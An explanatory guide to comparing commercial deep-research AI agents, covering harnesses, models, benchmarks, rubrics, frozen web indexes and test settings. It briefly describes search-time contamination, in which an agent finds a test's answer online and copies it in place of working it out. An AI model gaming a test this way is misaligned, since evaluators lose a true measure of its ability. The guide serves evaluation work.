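# Comparing commercial deep-research agents on the same professional task

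## What deep-research agents are and what an outsider can see of them

A deep-research agent is an AI system that takes a single request in ordinary language, plans how to answer it, searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a report with citations. This takes minutes, sometimes most of an hour, while a chatbot usually replies in seconds. Google's developer guide, *Gemini Deep Research agent*, lists market analysis, due diligence and literature reviews among the suggested uses.

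Someone choosing a deep-research agent for professional work can compare the products by giving them all the same task. But the well-known ones are closed-source, so outsiders cannot inspect the model, its instructions, its search tools or its code, or hold them constant. An evaluator sees only the request, the report and whatever the company chooses to display in between.

The term "deep research" has no agreed definition, as Yu (2026) notes in *Deep Research of Deep Research*. Xu and Peng (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Deep Research*, define it broadly enough to include experimental design as well as literature search, and under that definition they found more than 80 systems to analyse. They exclude tools that handle only one stage of research, such as the literature-search service Elicit, and ordinary chatbots, which can answer a research question but don't carry out the whole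 process by themselves. The commercial products have a narrower scope than this definition allows, and mostly search, read and write.

### From request to report

One example request in Google's guide is to research the competitive landscape of cloud GPUs (rented chips of the kind that run AI models). The agent first drafts a plan, which might list the providers to cover and the points to compare. According to *Deep research in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's help page for its equivalent feature, ChatGPT may ask a few clarifying questions at this stage, and the user can edit the plan before work starts.

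Then the agent writes search queries, opens some of the results and reads them. It may revise the plan and search again if, for example, a price list turns out to be two years old or an article mentions a provider that the plan missed. When it has enough material, or runs out of time, it writes the report and attaches its sources. Google summarizes the cycle as "Plan -> Search -> Read -> Iterate -> Output".

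A language model cannot do this alone because it only produces output such as text. Yu describes how software makes it possible. The software, called the harness, sends the user's request to the model, which returns text. If that text contains a tool call (a formatted instruction, such as a query to run or a page to open), the harness carries it out, adds the result to what the model has already received, and calls the model again. This repeats until a stopping condition is met, and then the user gets the answer. The harness also gives the model its instructions, tools, memory and budget, so two companies could put the same model into different harnesses and get quite different reports.

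Google publishes rough figures for how much work its agents do. A typical task on the standard agent takes about 80 searches, 250,000 tokens of input (a token is a word or a piece of one) and 60,000 tokens of output, and costs $1 to $3. The more thorough version, Deep Research Max, might use up to 160 searches and 900,000 tokens of input, for $3 to $7. Most tasks should finish within 20 minutes, and the limit is 60 minutes. Sixty thousand tokens is about 45,000 words of English, so most of the output is presumably plans, queries and reasoning that don't appear in the report.

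A run is one attempt by one product at one task. It is a long chain of steps in which each query can depend on what earlier pages contained, so one different search result near the start can lead to a different report. The trace is the part of this chain that the product shows the evaluator, which can include the plan, the queries, the pages visited and the displayed reasoning.

### The products since 2024

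Google came first. In December 2024 it released a version of Gemini Deep Research that ran on its Gemini 1.5 Pro model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google upgrades Gemini Deep Research's search and problem-solving capabilities* (2025). Xu and Peng describe the releases that followed. OpenAI released its own Deep Research, which ran on its o3 reasoning model, in February 2025. Perplexity, an AI search company, launched a free product of the same name that month, using the Chinese open model DeepSeek-R1. Anthropic added a Research feature to its Claude assistant in April.

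xAI's chatbot Grok 3 had a DeepSearch mode and then also a slower DeeperSearch. These were lighter affairs, at least at first: in a trial for The Decoder's *Grok 3 adds deeper search and AI image editing capabilities*, DeepSearch took about a minute to answer a question about the latest AI news. Manus, which appeared in March 2025, is a general-purpose agent that also writes code and prepares budgets, with research as one job among many.

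The internals of these products have changed several times since then. According to its developer changelog, Google opened its agent to developers on December 11, 2025, released two successors (Deep Research and Deep Research Max) on April 21, 2026, and scheduled the original's shutdown for October 23, 2026. In *Deep Research Max*, Haas and Tadepalli (2026) named Gemini 3.1 Pro as the model in the successors. Google has since released Gemini 4 Argon as a separate model, and it now describes the agent only as "Powered by Gemini" in the opening of its guide.

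OpenAI is even vaguer about which model its agent uses. The Decoder's *Google launches Deep Research and Deep Research Max agents* reports that the agent moved to GPT-5.2 after an update in February 2026. By November, the help page referred only to "the latest models". OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for October list GPT-6 Sol in the Chat tab for Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers, and GPT-6 Luna there for users of the free plan and the cheaper Go plan. But they list different models for other parts of ChatGPT, so they don't establish whether the agent uses GPT-6.

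Even the owner's name needs checking for Grok and Manus. According to the third-party profile *Grok*, xAI became SpaceXAI in July 2026 and has retired the DeepSearch label. A closer match today may be the model in Cloudflare's listing *Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent*, which uses several agents in parallel on deep-research tasks. Readers can therefore no longer find the "Grok DeepSearch" in older comparisons under that name.

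Meta announced its purchase of Manus in December 2025, Chinese regulators ordered the deal undone in April 2026, and Manus resumed independent operations on September 1, according to 吕 (2026), *Manus 2.0独立回归，直面大厂Agent竞争*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The article also reports that in August, Manus told some users to back up their data and deleted some of the data from after the Meta deal, which is a worrying precedent for anyone who keeps test records in a vendor's account. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, has since raised more than $500 million, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). DW notes that Manus does not build its own model. It builds the harness, which in Manus 2.0 is called Cascade.

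The table sets out the names, owners and models. Its last column carries dates because some of the information is old.

| Product | Owner | Current name or version | Model, and date of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research, in the app | Google | Deep Research in Gemini Apps | User's choice of "Pro" or "Thinking", depending on plan (January 2026) |
| Gemini Deep Research agent, for developers | Google | Deep Research and Deep Research Max, both April 2026 previews | Gemini 3.1 Pro (April 2026) |
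| ChatGPT deep research | OpenAI | Deep research in ChatGPT | "Latest models" (November 2026); GPT-5.2 (after February 2026) |
| Perplexity Deep Research | Perplexity | Deep Research (2025) | DeepSeek-R1 (2025) |
| Grok | SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | DeepSearch label retired; Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent for developers | Grok 4.20 (2026) |
| Manus | Butterfly Effect | Manus 2.0 (September 2026) | Other companies' models, including Anthropic's (2025) |

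### The layers of a product

At least six layers combine to produce a report. The model writes the text and the tool calls, and the harness runs the loop. The search index is the store of pages that a query can turn up. Page access determines which of those pages the agent can then open and read. The compute budget limits how long it works and how many searches it makes. The interface governs what the user can ask for beforehand and what the user sees afterwards. For Google's developer agent and OpenAI's deep research, the two with the fullest public documentation here, the position in late 2026 was roughly this:

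| Layer | What the user can set | What the company discloses | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Latest or legacy model (OpenAI); standard agent or Max (Google) | A model family, sometimes a version | The exact version on a given day |
| Harness | The research plan; connections to outside tools or apps | The broad cycle | Built-in instructions, handling of memory |
| Search index | Named sites only (OpenAI); web search on or off (Google) | Google's agent uses Google Search by default | Why one page ranks above another |
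| Page access | Uploaded files, connected data sources | The kinds of source the agent can use | How much of each page reaches the model |
| Compute budget | Little beyond the choice of agent or subscription | Typical searches and a time cap (Google) | How the agent decides that it has read enough |
| Interface | Charts and reasoning summaries on or off (Google) | The report, its sources, some record of progress | The full reasoning |

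People ask first which model an agent runs on, but the product's name is a poor guide to this. In *Build with Gemini Deep Research*, Haas and Basu Mallick announced that Google's December 2025 agent ran on Gemini 3 Pro. By late April 2026, *Deep Research 预览版*, the Chinese edition of Google's model page for that agent, listed Gemini 3.1 Pro under the same agent code, but still gave December 2025 as the date of the latest update. The likely explanation is that in March, according to the changelog, Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview and redirected its name to the newer model. An evaluator who tested the agent in January and another who tested it in April probably tested different models, even though the agent's name was the same.

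The underlying model can also change in the middle of one evaluator's work. The Decoder's *Deep research feature now available to free ChatGPT users* reports that in 2025 ChatGPT automatically moved paying users to a lighter version, on the smaller o4-mini model, once they had used up their monthly allowance. The standard allowance on a Plus subscription was ten tasks a month, so anyone who ran fifteen in a month on one such account would have mixed results from two models.

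The search index and page access fail in different ways. An agent may never find the decisive document, or it may find it and hit a paywall. Access also varies between users of the same product. OpenAI lets deep research draw on connected apps and subscription data services, depending on the plan, the region and the account's permissions. Haas and Tadepalli describe work with the financial-data companies FactSet, S&P Global and PitchBook to let shared customers bring paid data into Google's agent. A bank's analyst and a student could therefore give the same product the same prompt and have it search quite different sources.

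### One brand, three things to test

"Gemini" in a table of results might mean the consumer app, the agent that Google sells through an API (the interface by which a developer's software calls a service), or the bare model, which a developer calls directly and runs in a harness built by someone other than Google.

Haas and Tadepalli write that the API agent uses the same research infrastructure as the Gemini app, but the two differ in their settings and release dates. According to the January 2026 version of Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps*, app users always get a plan and press a button to start. They can choose between models, depending on their subscription, and add Gmail or Drive as a source. The API agent skips the plan review by default and starts immediately. When the December 2025 agent went on sale to developers, 9to5Google reported that the improvements would reach the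 consumer apps "soon", so for a while the same brand covered an old system and a new one.

The bare model is even less like the commercial agent, because it lacks the company's harness and possibly some of the agent's training. Haas and Basu Mallick say Google trained its December agent specifically to reduce false statements and improve reports. Google also published separate scores for that agent and for Gemini 3 Pro on its own, which it would have had no reason to do if one score could represent both.

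Published charts mix deep-research agents with general models. When Google launched its new agent in April 2026, it compared the agent with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6. The Decoder objected that GPT-5.4, though good at searching the web, was not tuned for deep research, and that OpenAI's own research agent was running on GPT-5.2 at the time. The chart therefore did not compare Google's research agent with OpenAI's.

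A score depends on the harness, search tool and budget as well as the model, so changing any of them can change the score even if the model stays the same. Evaluators deal with this in two main ways. An as-deployed comparison tests whole products as buyers get them, each with its own tools, settings and budget. A matched-tools comparison puts every model into the same harness with the same search tool and documents, sometimes using a frozen collection instead of the live web. Evaluators learn more about the models this way, but less about the products on sale.

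### Terms for grading

For tasks with one correct answer, answer-only scoring checks the final answer against a key and ignores how the agent reached it. This is not enough for a long report. A verifier is a yes-or-no check on one fact, number or required element, such as whether the report gives the right price for a named chip. A rubric is a fixed list of criteria, often weighted, for grading the whole report. The grader may be a person or a language model, known as an LLM judge. In a pairwise comparison, a human or LLM judge decides which of two reports on the same task is better, and ties may or may not be allowed.

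Search-time contamination occurs when an agent finds the test question, its source or its answer online during a run and copies what it was supposed to work out. Unlike the older concern that a model saw the test during training, this problem can affect a model that finished training before anyone wrote the question.

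## Deciding what the comparison should answer and writing the task

An evaluator has to decide which question a comparison of deep-research agents should answer before choosing the test, because a product can do well on one question and badly on another. A bank might want to know which product to buy for its analysts, while a researcher might want to know which underlying model reasons better. A manager might only want to know whether any of the products is good enough to use, or whether one of them beats an expert or an ordinary web search.

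Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, argue that AI researchers tend to go straight from a broad concept to an instrument for measuring it, with little attempt to define the concept. For the bank, "good at research" might mean "produces a revenue figure that the finance director can use without checking it again", which rules out many quiz-style tests. Draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, also starts with defining the objectives, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

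### Matching the test to the claim

A buyer needs an as-deployed comparison because they will get the whole product. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), which presents a system from the Chinese company Meituan, includes one. Meituan's team ran the deep-research modes of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude in their official apps, with each company's own tools and budget. The team still had to pick a model in each app, and chose Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

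Meituan's own system came first on all three public benchmarks, though on one of them it beat ChatGPT by only 0.30 points out of 100. ChatGPT came first on Meituan's in-house benchmark by 0.55 points, and neither of these leads is large enough to decide which agent to buy.

A claim that one model is better than another requires testing both with the same tools. Meituan did this with two versions of its own model. The older version averaged 47.0 across the three benchmarks in a simple loop of searching, reading and then writing, and 58.1 in Meituan's new harness. The newer version averaged 62.1 in the new harness. So the harness added about 11 points and the newer model about 4. Meituan reports no result for the newer model in the simple loop, where the gain from the model might have been quite different.

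A claim about harnesses needs the opposite arrangement, in which different systems run on the same model. *Deep Academic Survey* (2026), which presents a system for writing literature surveys, ran several published survey-writing systems on Qwen3.5. It kept these results separate from those of GPT Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research, which ran with their own settings. The shared-model group also included a simple program that drafts a survey directly from information about the papers, with no planning or review. This program is a control arm, a simpler way of doing the same task that lets the evaluator see what the other systems' extra components add.

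Deciding whether a product is good enough requires a threshold but no ranking, since all the products might pass, or none. Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026), in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, accepted a report only if it passed at least 80% of its verifiers and averaged at least 2.5 out of 3 on an expert's rubric, with no zeros. Another job might need a stricter or looser threshold. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that no accuracy threshold is right everywhere, and that the assessor should justify the evidence required in terms of how severe the errors are, whether anyone can reverse them and what the alternatives are. A wrong figure matters more in a published prospectus, where it could lead to a court case, than in an internal draft.

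To claim that a product beats an expert, the evaluator needs an expert who does the same task from the same files, and graders who don't know which report is whose. This is less expensive than it sounds if there are only a few tasks. *FrontierFinance* (Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026) cites expert times for 27 finance questions, with a median of 20 minutes for the easiest quarter of the questions and an hour for the hardest quarter. A long market report would take far longer.

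A comparison that makes a claim about ordinary search has to include ordinary search as one of its conditions, and the same paper has a good example. Zhang and colleagues, who work at the finance AI company Samaya, tested three models on 220 investment-research requests using only each model's built-in web search. They then ran the same models in a harness with six tools, including a search of US company filings and a calculator. With the harness, the share of grading criteria met rose from 33.0% to 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 20.7% to 43.5% for GPT 5.5, but barely changed for Gemini 3.1 Pro, going from 30.7% to 30.5%.

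Samaya concludes that the harness matters more than the model, but the model also made a difference in its tests. Nine models in the same six-tool harness scored from 30.5% to 49.2%.

### A small test with a useful control

In October 2026, Mikah Sargent, host of the podcast *Hands-On AI*, asked four products the same question about upgrading a Sacramento home to a heat pump. The reports had to cover rebates, tax credits and questions to ask an installer. Sargent added ChatGPT with regular web search as a control and checked every answer against a key built from official sources, according to the episode page, TWiT's *Is AI Deep Research Worth the Wait?* (2026). The results below come from the accompanying article, TWiT's *ChatGPT vs. Gemini vs. Claude vs. Perplexity* (2026).

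| Product | Minutes | Sources | Accuracy | Cleanup needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, regular search (control) | 2.5 | 12, mostly official | Correct on all key rebate and tax-credit facts | Minimal |
| ChatGPT, deep research | 4 | 7 | Major tax-credit mistake | Extensive |
| Claude | 5 | 50, many repetitive or indirect | Generally correct | Moderate |
| Perplexity | 6 | 17, all official | Precise and up to date | Light |
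| Gemini | 7 | 40, mostly blogs and vendors | Lacked current official information | Heavy |

Without the control, Perplexity would have looked like the winner, and the comparison would not have shown that an ordinary search did at least as well in under half the time. The most striking result came from the two ChatGPT modes, where the slower one got the tax credit wrong. The modes may run on different models, though, so the research process didn't necessarily cause the error.

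With one question and one reported result per product, the test can't rank the four. A second run might have reversed some of the results. It does show that a deep-research mode can do worse than ordinary search on a practical question with a checkable answer, and one case is enough for that. (TWiT labels the article "AI-generated, human-reviewed", so anyone relying on the details should check them against the episode.)

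### What makes a task usable

Unlike many test prompts, Sargent's question had a person who needed the answer and an official key to check it against. A professional task also needs a deliverable with a stated reader and format. If the request is only to "research European heat-pump subsidies", a two-page memo and a forty-page survey are both reasonable responses, and the score depends on which one the grader prefers.

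The task also needs a cut-off date, because the right answer to a question about a company's "latest quarter" changes every three months. Zhang and colleagues describe three ways to deal with this. The evaluator can ask only questions whose answers never change, but that excludes most of finance. The evaluator can instead freeze the documents, but that leaves the agent with a much smaller and less varied collection than the web. Zhang and colleagues chose the third way, which was to put a date on every request, tell the agent to answer as of that date, and write the criteria to match. They also excluded forecasts, because an agent that can see later web pages could look up what happened.

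At least some parts of the task should have one right answer. FrontierFinance includes a request for the number of people US Steel employs, which is easy to check. It also includes a request for US-listed companies with exposure to robotics, for which two analysts could produce different but equally good lists. Zhang and colleagues concede that an answer resembling the experts' list may outscore an equally good one that doesn't, but argue that this averages out over many requests. An evaluator with a single shared task can't rely on averaging, so the checkable parts matter more.

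Experts should then review the task before it is given to any product. At Samaya, one panel, with help from AI agents, removed subjective wording, repetition and requirements to use one particular source when several would do. A second panel checked that a grader could mark each criterion as met or unmet, and that the evidence was available without a paywall. The paywall check is especially important for an as-deployed comparison. If only one product has subscription access to the decisive database, the evaluator should know that before running the comparison.

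Finally, the solution should not be on the web. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) examines how finding solutions during a search inflates agents' scores on public benchmarks. This contamination is hard to detect afterward in closed-source systems. According to the same paper, Gemini Deep Research shows only the addresses it visited and summaries of what it retrieved. DeepResearch Bench II, one of the benchmarks that Meituan used, takes its tasks from published expert articles and penalizes reports that cite a blocked original. The penalty presumably misses an agent that reads the article without citing it. Unpublished files are safer, whether the evaluator invents them or uses finished work that its owner allows outsiders to process.

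### Users, experts and generators

Evaluators get their tasks from three main sources. One is requests from real users, which are useful because somebody wanted the answer. Perplexity, for example, drew on requests to its own deep-research product for its DRACO benchmark. But people learn what a product can do and stop asking it for things it can't, so tasks from one company's logs may favour that company's product. User requests also tend to lack a stated reader or an answer key, which someone has to add.

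Experts can supply both. They can also include difficulties they know from their own work, as Asthana and colleagues did with footnotes that contradict the main text. But relying on experts limits how many tasks can be written, and experts tend to write tasks that suit their speciality and that they know how to grade.

The employer's interests can matter too. Samaya's experts wrote more than 4,500 requests. The company published 220 of them and kept about 4,300 for internal development and future releases. Its own system scored highest on the published set, with 56.0% against 49.2% for the best outside model. Samaya may well have the better finance agent, but it could also develop that agent using thousands of other requests from the same experts.

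Software that generates tasks is by far the cheapest source of them. In *DeepResearch Arena*, Wan, Yang and colleagues (2025) turned transcripts of more than 200 academic seminars into over 10,000 research tasks. Their software picked out promising ideas from each discussion, wrote tasks around them and ranked the tasks in pairwise comparisons. They chose seminars because published papers and web pages may already be in a model's training data, whereas seminar recordings, they argue, seldom are. They also considered expert-written sets too small and lacking in the spontaneity of real research. But the seminar recordings were public, so an agent with web access might still find them. Ideas raised in seminars are also very different from the jobs clients pay for.

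### DRBench Pro and its professional tasks

*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for "professional" deep-research agents. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote its tasks using Wikipedia, and no practitioner wrote any of them.

The process starts with two Wikipedia articles in each of 24 fields, which range from finance to fashion. Software follows links up to three steps from each article, and Claude selects which to keep, producing a tree of about 1,500 linked topics. Claude then picks three groups of ten branches from each tree, each of which becomes a task, making 2 × 24 × 3 = 144 tasks. For every task, Claude writes a broad research request, which the agent sees, and one hidden criterion for each link in the ten branches. A report meets a criterion if it covers the relationship between the two linked topics. There are 44,102 criteria, or about 306 per task.

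The LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, decides whether the report meets each criterion. From these verdicts Huang and colleagues calculate breadth (how well the report covers the ten branches) and depth (how far it follows chains of related facts, with less credit for a remote fact if the link leading to it is missing). The task score is the geometric mean of the two:

$$S=\sqrt{B\times D}$$

A report with a breadth of 64 and a depth of 36 therefore scores 48, slightly below the ordinary average of 50.

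Claude Opus 5 with its built-in web search came first of the 16 agents, with 57.0%, followed by Grok 4.5 with 51.0%. The best of the three dedicated deep-research systems was OpenAI's o3 Deep Research, with 49.5%. Perplexity's system scored 46.1% and Qwen's 35.2%. As in Sargent's trial, two general models with ordinary search tools beat every dedicated research system. However, o3 is an old model, and a newer research agent might have done better.

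Seven models also ran with matched tools, searching a frozen copy of English Wikipedia instead of the web. Qwen3.8 Max scored 47.9% in this setup, against 36.5% with its own web search. Huang and colleagues attribute the gap to different patterns of exploration. A simpler possible explanation is that the criteria come from Wikipedia, which was the only source the agent could search in the frozen version.

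The team checked its tasks fairly thoroughly. Reviewers rated all 144 requests good for research value and for being answerable from public information. In a sample of 24 requests, only 8 of 7,385 hidden topic names appeared in the wording. Three experts also rated 72 reports, and their rankings agreed well with the benchmark's (correlations of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement).

In their most useful check, Huang and colleagues tested whether the choice of generator affected the results. They had Kimi K2.6, another company's model, rebuild ten of the tasks, and compared four agents on both versions. All four scored lower on Kimi's tasks. Claude Opus 5 still came first, but its lead over Grok 4.5 shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. Ten tasks are too few to be sure, but a smaller lead is what one would expect if a model writes tasks that suit its own family. An evaluator who uses a generator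 should at least choose one from a company whose products aren't in the comparison.

DRBench Pro provides good evidence about coverage, which is only part of professional work. Someone who needs one correct revenue figure gains nothing from 300 related facts in the same report.

### An invented task: European revenue in euros

The following task is invented, and so is the company, Halvern Tools. An analyst must report Halvern's European revenue for 2025 to the finance director, in euros. The evaluator gives every product the same files and this request:

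> Using only the attached files, report Halvern's European revenue for 2025 in millions of euros, to one decimal place. Write a memo of no more than one page to the finance director. Show the calculation and cite the table, notes and exchange rate used. Treat 31 March 2026 as today's date.

The revenue table lists $480 million for Europe. According to a footnote, this includes $30 million of sales in the Middle East, which Halvern doesn't count as European and which the analyst must remove. A separate sheet gives the exchange rate as $1.08 per euro. The right answer is

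$$\frac{480-30}{1.08}\approx 416.7,$$

or about €416.7 million. An agent that misses the footnote divides 480 by 1.08 and gives €444.4 million, which is almost 7% too high and looks perfectly plausible.

An agent might also convert the $480 million first and then subtract the 30 million as if it were already in euros, which gives €414.4 million. That is within 1% of the right answer, so a key with a 1% tolerance would accept it. The evaluator should set the tolerance at €0.1 million either way, which allows for rounding but excludes both errors.

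Similarly, the request specifies the supplied rate because an agent could otherwise look up a different average rate for 2025 and give a different but defensible figure.

The rubric for the memo can be short:

- The memo gives European revenue as €416.7 million, within the tolerance.
- It deducts the $30 million and cites the footnote.
- It shows the conversion at $1.08 per euro and cites the rate sheet.
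- It fits on one page, and the finance director can find the figure immediately.

The first three items are verifiers. The last one involves some judgement, so the evaluator should write down what a pass looks like.

The Halvern task tests careful reading and arithmetic, with no web search. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), content validity means that a test covers all the relevant aspects of what it is supposed to measure. The Halvern task would have very little content validity as a test of deep research in general, but rather more as a test of whether a product can prepare a figure like this from a company's files.

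### Fixing the rules before the first run

The evaluator should put the answer key, tolerance, rubric and weights in a dated file before the first run. Otherwise, if three of four products answer €444.4 million, the evaluator might decide that the footnote was ambiguous and accept both figures. Or if one product gives the wrong figure in a beautifully written memo, the evaluator might decide that presentation deserves half the marks. Either change could be reasonable, but the evaluator would be making it knowing which products it helps.

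The file should also give the rules for excluding runs. Some runs will produce nothing usable, and leaving them out can change the result. In *Deep Academic Survey*, one system exceeded a 12-hour limit, so it appears only in the analysis of which systems finished. In Meituan's comparison, the products have different numbers of scored tasks, so their averages don't all cover the same set of tasks.

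How to treat a failed run depends on what the comparison is meant to show. If it compares products as deployed, a missing memo should normally count as a failure, because a product that times out would also leave a buyer without a memo. If it compares how well models reason, the evaluator can repeat a run after a failed file upload, since the failure isn't evidence about the model. For the Halvern task, the rule might be that each product gets 60 minutes, a missing memo scores zero, and the evaluator repeats a run only if the upload failed or the company reported an outage.

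Mistakes in the task will still turn up. Having a colleague do the task by hand will reveal many of them, as will a trial run on a product outside the comparison. If the evaluator discovers an error in the answer key after the real runs have started, they should correct it, regrade every output, including those that passed, and report the change with the scores.

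## Making tool access and settings comparable

An as-deployed comparison supports a claim about whole products, such as "in the first week of November, with these settings, ChatGPT's reports were better than Gemini's", but does not show why they were better. A matched-tools comparison supports a claim about models, but only about how well they work with the tools the evaluator picked.

Changing the tools can change the ranking. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on the same 830 difficult factual questions with the same collection of documents. Each model was run with more than one retriever, the software that selects documents for a query. With BM25, an old method that matches words, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 19.0% of the questions correctly, ahead of Claude Opus 4 (15.5%), GPT-4.1 (14.6%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (14.3%). With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which uses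 a neural network to match meaning, Gemini rose to only 28.7%, while the other three reached 35% to 37%. GPT-5 came first with both retrievers, at 55.9% and 70.1%. A lead of four or five points in a matched-tools comparison may therefore depend on the search tool, so evaluators should try two if their budget allows.

### How a frozen web works

Giving every model the same search tool doesn't ensure a fair comparison if the tool searches the live web. The benchmark in *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) sends all its searches through Tavily, a commercial search service. The same query can return different pages on different days because websites change and Tavily can update its ranking without notice. *DeepResearchGym* (2025) raises the same objection to commercial search services in general. One solution is a frozen web, a stored copy of many pages that every model searches instead of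 the live ones.

RetroSearch is a frozen web built by FutureSearch, a company that sells AI research and forecasting. Bosse, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research Bench*, explain how it works. When the company creates a task, its software runs broad searches on the subject, uses the results to come up with narrower searches, and saves the pages it finds. A task that asks for a single number typically has about 15,000 stored pages, and one that asks for evidence on a topic has about 111,000. Then, whenever an agent sends a query during a test:

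1. RetroSearch runs the query on live Google.
2. It looks for each result among the stored pages, and then in public archives such as Common Crawl.
3. It drops any result for which it has no stored copy.
4. A language model writes a new snippet for each remaining result, using the beginning of the stored page.
5. The agent receives the list in Google's usual format and can open the stored copies.

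This freezes the pages, but Google's current ranking still determines their order. If an obscure 2024 article turned out to be important in 2026, Google may now rank it higher, which would help the agent. Bosse and colleagues expect the effect to be small but hadn't tested it.

The web snapshot service built for *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, returned none of 1,100 items that appeared after their cut-off dates. But it slightly favoured research papers and software packages that became prominent later, about as much as live search does.

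The same benchmark's developers tested a simpler alternative, searching the live web and filtering results by publication date. They had a model forecast 150 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, after the outcomes were known. With the snapshot, the model did about as well as the market had at the time. With only the date filter, it beat the market by 0.052 on the Brier score (a measure of forecasting error), because later information got through. Telling a commercial agent to ignore anything published after a certain date is probably even less reliable than a filter.

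BrowseComp-Plus keeps the ranking fixed too, because the retriever runs on the evaluator's own computers. Its questions come from BrowseComp, an earlier set of 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find. To build the collection, Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 each question and its answer and asked for web pages that supported every clue. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the pages, after which 830 questions remained. The team also split each question into about seven simpler ones, searched Google for those, and added the results as distractors. The collection has 100,195 documents, of which an average of about six contain evidence for any given question.

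An agent gets five results per query and sees only the first 512 tokens of each. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6% when it could also open whole documents, and to 93.5% when it had all the evidence from the start. Most of the difficulty for GPT-4.1 was therefore in finding the right documents. A commercial agent finds documents with a search system that outsiders can't replace.

A hundred thousand documents is tiny compared with the web. Chen and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with 9.77 million documents (nearly a hundred times as many, though they say ten) and concluded that the ranking of agents and retrievers stayed the same. This is weak evidence because they tested only two models, and neither got much more than 10% of the questions right on either collection. *CORE* (2026) has since tested agents on the original collection and on a version with 553 million documents.

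### Whether frozen and live results agree

Bosse and colleagues ran 11 models on both the live web and RetroSearch. The two rankings are similar, with a rank correlation of about 0.9 calculated from the published averages. But on the live web, o3 led with 0.51 out of 1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came fourth with 0.45, while on RetroSearch they tied for first with 0.46.

Nine of the 11 models also scored lower on the frozen web, possibly because it lacked some useful pages. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the opposite for one small model, which did somewhat worse with live search on tasks that needed a lot of searching. The stored documents in that test were highly relevant, which made the frozen version easier. In the revised version of *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5 scored 59.9% with live Google, higher than with BM25 on the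 frozen documents but well below its score with the better retriever. A frozen web can therefore be harder or easier than the live one, so an evaluator shouldn't rank frozen and live scores together.

Models may also answer old questions from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that, without search, models answered 20% to 44% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions but less than 2% of a new set about recent and obscure facts. Rankings on the original BrowseComp correlated at 0.87 with those on its Chinese counterpart, but at only 0.74 with those on the new set. Freezing the web does not stop models from answering from memory, so the evaluator should also run each model without tools to see which questions it can already answer.

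### Why closed products can't use a frozen web

Bosse and colleagues also tested 11 commercial research products, including Grok DeepSearch and the deep-research modes of ChatGPT and Gemini. They could not connect the products to RetroSearch because each company's harness calls its own search tools on its own servers, so the products used the live web. The evaluators also had to skip about a quarter of the tasks when testing the products, because those tasks had published solutions that they could block only for their own agents.

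FutureSearch's updated benchmark covers newer models but no longer includes commercial research tools, according to its *A guide for LLM assisted web research*. The June 2026 leaderboard still lists only models.

Google's developer agent might be an exception, because developers can turn off its web search and could, in principle, connect a tool that searches a frozen collection. But the evaluator would then be testing the agent without Google Search, and few buyers would use it that way.

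### Settings that the evaluator can control

The evaluator of a closed product still has about ten things to set or at least record.

| Setting | Choice | Reason | Sign that it went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription tier | The tier the buyer would pay for, with enough allowance for every run | Tiers can differ in models and limits | A notice about limits, or suddenly shorter reports |
| Model | The default in every product, or the strongest in every product | A light model in one product can decide the result | The label in the menu changes between runs |
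| Effort level | The default everywhere, or the highest everywhere | Effort affects how much the agent searches | A run ends unusually fast with few sources |
| Uploaded files | The same files in a format every product can read | Some products can't read some formats | The report ignores a table or footnote |
| Connectors | Off, unless the buyer would use them | Private data gives one product more to work with | The report cites an email or a subscription database |
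| Memory and personalisation | Off, or a new account | Earlier chats may contain the task or its answer | The report mentions the user's job or an earlier run |
| Region | The same country for every account | Features and search results vary by place | Prices or laws from the wrong country |
| Language | One language for the request, and a stated language for the report | Products may search different sources in different languages | A report or most of its sources in another language |
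| Date | All runs within a few days, alternating between products | The web and the products change | One report cites news that came after the other runs |
| Questions and plans | The same scripted reply to every product | A helpful reply can give away part of the answer | A chat contains a fact that the request lacked |

Much of this is common sense and evaluators' practice, and few people have measured how much each setting matters. Chen and colleagues did measure effort level, by running OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B at different levels with the better retriever. At low effort it made about 2 searches per question and got 13.4% right, and at high effort it made about 24 and got 34.6% right.

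Higher effort settings don't always improve results. On FutureSearch's leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6 rises from 0.514 at low effort to 0.553 at high effort, while Gemini 3 Flash falls from 0.498 to 0.479. Running every product at its highest setting is a clear rule, but it may not show each one at its best.

The model menu needs checking before every run because a product may open with a different option from last time. In *ReportBench*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) made sure that ChatGPT was using the standard version of deep research rather than the lighter one. In Gemini, they checked that the separate switches for the 2.5 Pro model and Deep Research were both on. They also collected all their reports within 12 days in July 2025.

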